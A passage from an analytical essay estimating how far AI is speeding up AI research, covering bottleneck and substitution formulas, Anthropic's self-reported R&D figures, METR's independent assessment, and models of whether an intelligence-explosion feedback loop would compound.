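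U = [v·s^(σ−1) + (1 − v)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the total speed-up, and σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is 0, every project needs the same mix of work, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches U = s^v, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case.

| Checkable share v | Total speed-up if σ = 0 | Total speed-up if σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
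| 0.6 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.99 | 33.6 | 48.1 |

All these figures assume s = 50. When much of the work is still hard to check, the total depends heavily on whether plentiful code can make up for scarce judgment.

Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how far code can replace other research work. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every project needed the same mix of work, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of the other work. Since the increase was eightfold, either researchers can partly replace other work with code, or much of the new code is worth little.

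If the code is as valuable as before, the Cobb–Douglas case gives a speed-up of 8^0.5 = 2.83 per researcher. Kwa gets similar answers for a wide range of values of σ. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and he borrows a rough formula for this from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive would then make progress only 1.77 times as fast. They would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

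Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. It may also write code for what Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks", low-value work that people wouldn't have bothered to do by hand. If AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy as a person's, a guess based on an older experiment, Kwa's estimate for a researcher falls to about 2.

### Rewards for the best attempt

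In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Jason Wei gives a reason to expect steep returns in AI research even though so much of it fails. He says success is measured by "the best five works in your career, not the average". A researcher can have dozens of failed projects in a year and still be very successful with one seminal result every few years. In soccer, by contrast, a single mistake by a defender can lose the game.

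Wei was writing about human careers, but AI systems can make many more attempts than people can. Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve, and someone can recognize the best idea and ignore the rest. On average, the idea they pick will be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one if they choose from 10, and 3.2 better if they choose from 1,000.

The difficulty is recognizing the best idea. Suppose researchers try all 1,000 ideas on small models, and the random error in these tests is as large as the real differences between the ideas. The idea with the highest score will then be only about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a perfect test, researchers would have needed only about 55 ideas to do as well, so the noise wastes almost 95% of the attempts.

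Researchers can average out noise by repeating a small test, but repetition doesn't correct a bias towards methods that work only on small models. Testing every idea with full-scale training would cost too much. Wei's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of AI research that are most like mathematics.

AI research resembles mathematics least in safety. The developers of a model that millions of people use are more like a soccer defender, since one serious failure can outweigh many successes.

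### Anthropic's figures about its own research

Anthropic has published detailed evidence that AI is doing more of its research. All of these figures are self-reported.

The clearest result comes from a task Anthropic gives to every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

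As with AlphaProof, the models improved while the checker stayed the same, so this is good evidence of steep returns to skill on a checkable task. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that engineers have tuned for years would leave much less, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast.

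Anthropic also tested research judgment, which is harder to check. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

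Anthropic chose these moments because the person had done badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models seem to be getting better at avoiding mistakes that people make, but there is little sign they can match researchers at their best. That is a significant weakness if the best attempts matter most.

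The broadest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a prototype index of how much AI contributes to the company's research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

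Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

Even if the ratings are accurate, AI leading 26% of the work doesn't imply a large acceleration. If that work had taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by the bottleneck formula. Help with the rest could matter more. If AI made the 26% ten times as fast and another 64% twice as fast, and left the other 10% unchanged, research would go 2.2 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but with speeds like them AI could double the pace of research without being able to do most of it alone.

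### Failed papers and flat scores

An independent test suggests that the models can do the engineering and still produce poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

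Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. Authors may also judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI had improved most at work that is easy to check, because an experiment can be run correctly without answering an interesting question.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, rapid progress on mathematical problems hasn't carried over to the tasks that matter most for the feedback loop. But a flawed test can also produce flat scores, as SWE-bench Verified did, so flat scores alone can't show that research ability has stopped improving.

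### The overall pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's own estimates of the total effect used to be modest. In an April 2026 passage quoted by Kwa, it described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress. It also said the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment, as one would expect from the bottleneck argument.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*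 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published that review on November 5, alongside a more thorough investigation for which its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the investigation's main conclusion, that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

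The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

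April's finding that the rate of progress had not come close to doubling is therefore probably out of date. But benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR's conclusion is explicitly about well-specified tasks. The models could be improving twice as fast at such tasks while improving no faster than before at choosing research questions.

Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers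 go faster.

Anthropic's employees report gains far larger than a doubling. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 researchers was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model later estimated a gain of about 12 times, on average. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold gain would make research progress 3.9 times as fast with the same computing power.

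Timing could explain part of this gap, because Anthropic made most of the year's progress with weaker models. But people also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

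### AI's share of the acceleration

A faster pace implies a feedback loop only if AI is causing it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from the company expanding its computing power for training models faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them, and some of the acceleration comes from the added computing power.

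Under Greenblatt's formula, if the pace of progress doubles with no extra computing power, researchers must have become 3.5 times as productive. If the company also gave them 2.5 times as much computing power as it otherwise would have, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5. The researchers would then need to be only 1.7 times as productive, and their higher productivity would account for about 40% of the doubling.

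This dispute is partly about what counts as a cause, since the company might not have bought the extra computing power without AI to use it. But the distinction matters to whether the gains compound, because a better model can write more code within hours of its release, while more computing power requires money, chips and electricity.

### When a feedback loop compounds

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, it might happen only once. If checkable work takes half of the time, the bottleneck formula limits the total speedup to 2x, however good AI gets at that work. Progress would then stay at twice the old pace.

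*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains a common way of modeling what happens if AI can do all the research. Let A be how efficiently AI turns computing power into research. With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. A then grows at the rate

dA/dt = k·A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The number λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The number β is higher if new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. A grows exponentially if λ equals β, more slowly if λ is smaller, and faster if λ is larger.

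If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. A small difference in how quickly good ideas run out can therefore determine whether growth explodes or slows down.

Nobody expects A to become infinite, and the equation would stop being accurate well before then. A also measures only efficiency, so the equation leaves out gains in intelligence and may underestimate how far AI could go.

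However, the equation leaves out the time researchers need to find an improvement, train a new model with it and put that model to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time, and shows that A can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time approaches zero. If each generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, however large the improvements get.

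Mathematicians rarely have to wait to build on a result, because they can use a new lemma as soon as Lean accepts it. An AI company can use faster code almost as quickly, but it may have to wait months for a large training run to finish. Better methods could shorten the wait. Even without a shorter wait, four generations of models in a year could transform the field if each were much better than the last.

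METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its assessment.

### A measurement that would settle the question

To test whether the gains compound, a company could keep the number of researchers and the computing power fixed and change only the AI. Similar teams would get the same budget and three months to make training more efficient, some with the newest model and others with models from six or twelve months earlier. Nobody would have to work without AI, which avoids a problem METR had. According to Kwa, it couldn't run a randomized trial because so many programmers are now unwilling to work without AI.

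The company would then train a large model with each team's methods and measure how much less computing power it needed to reach the same level of ability. This would be expensive, but tests on small models could reward methods that don't work at full scale.

The experiment would also have to account for good ideas running out, so the company should repeat it with each new generation of models and include a team that still uses an old one. Suppose that each new model finds improvements 30% larger than its predecessor does from the same starting point, but that any given model's improvements shrink by 20% each generation because the easy ideas have gone. The improvements then grow by a factor of 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 per generation, which is just enough to compound. If any given model's improvements instead shrink by 30% each generation, the factor is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and progress gradually slows.

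The teams should choose their own research questions, because that choice is one of the hardest parts of AI research to check. If the company chose for them, the experiment would leave that part out, and the results could make the whole field look more like mathematics than it is.
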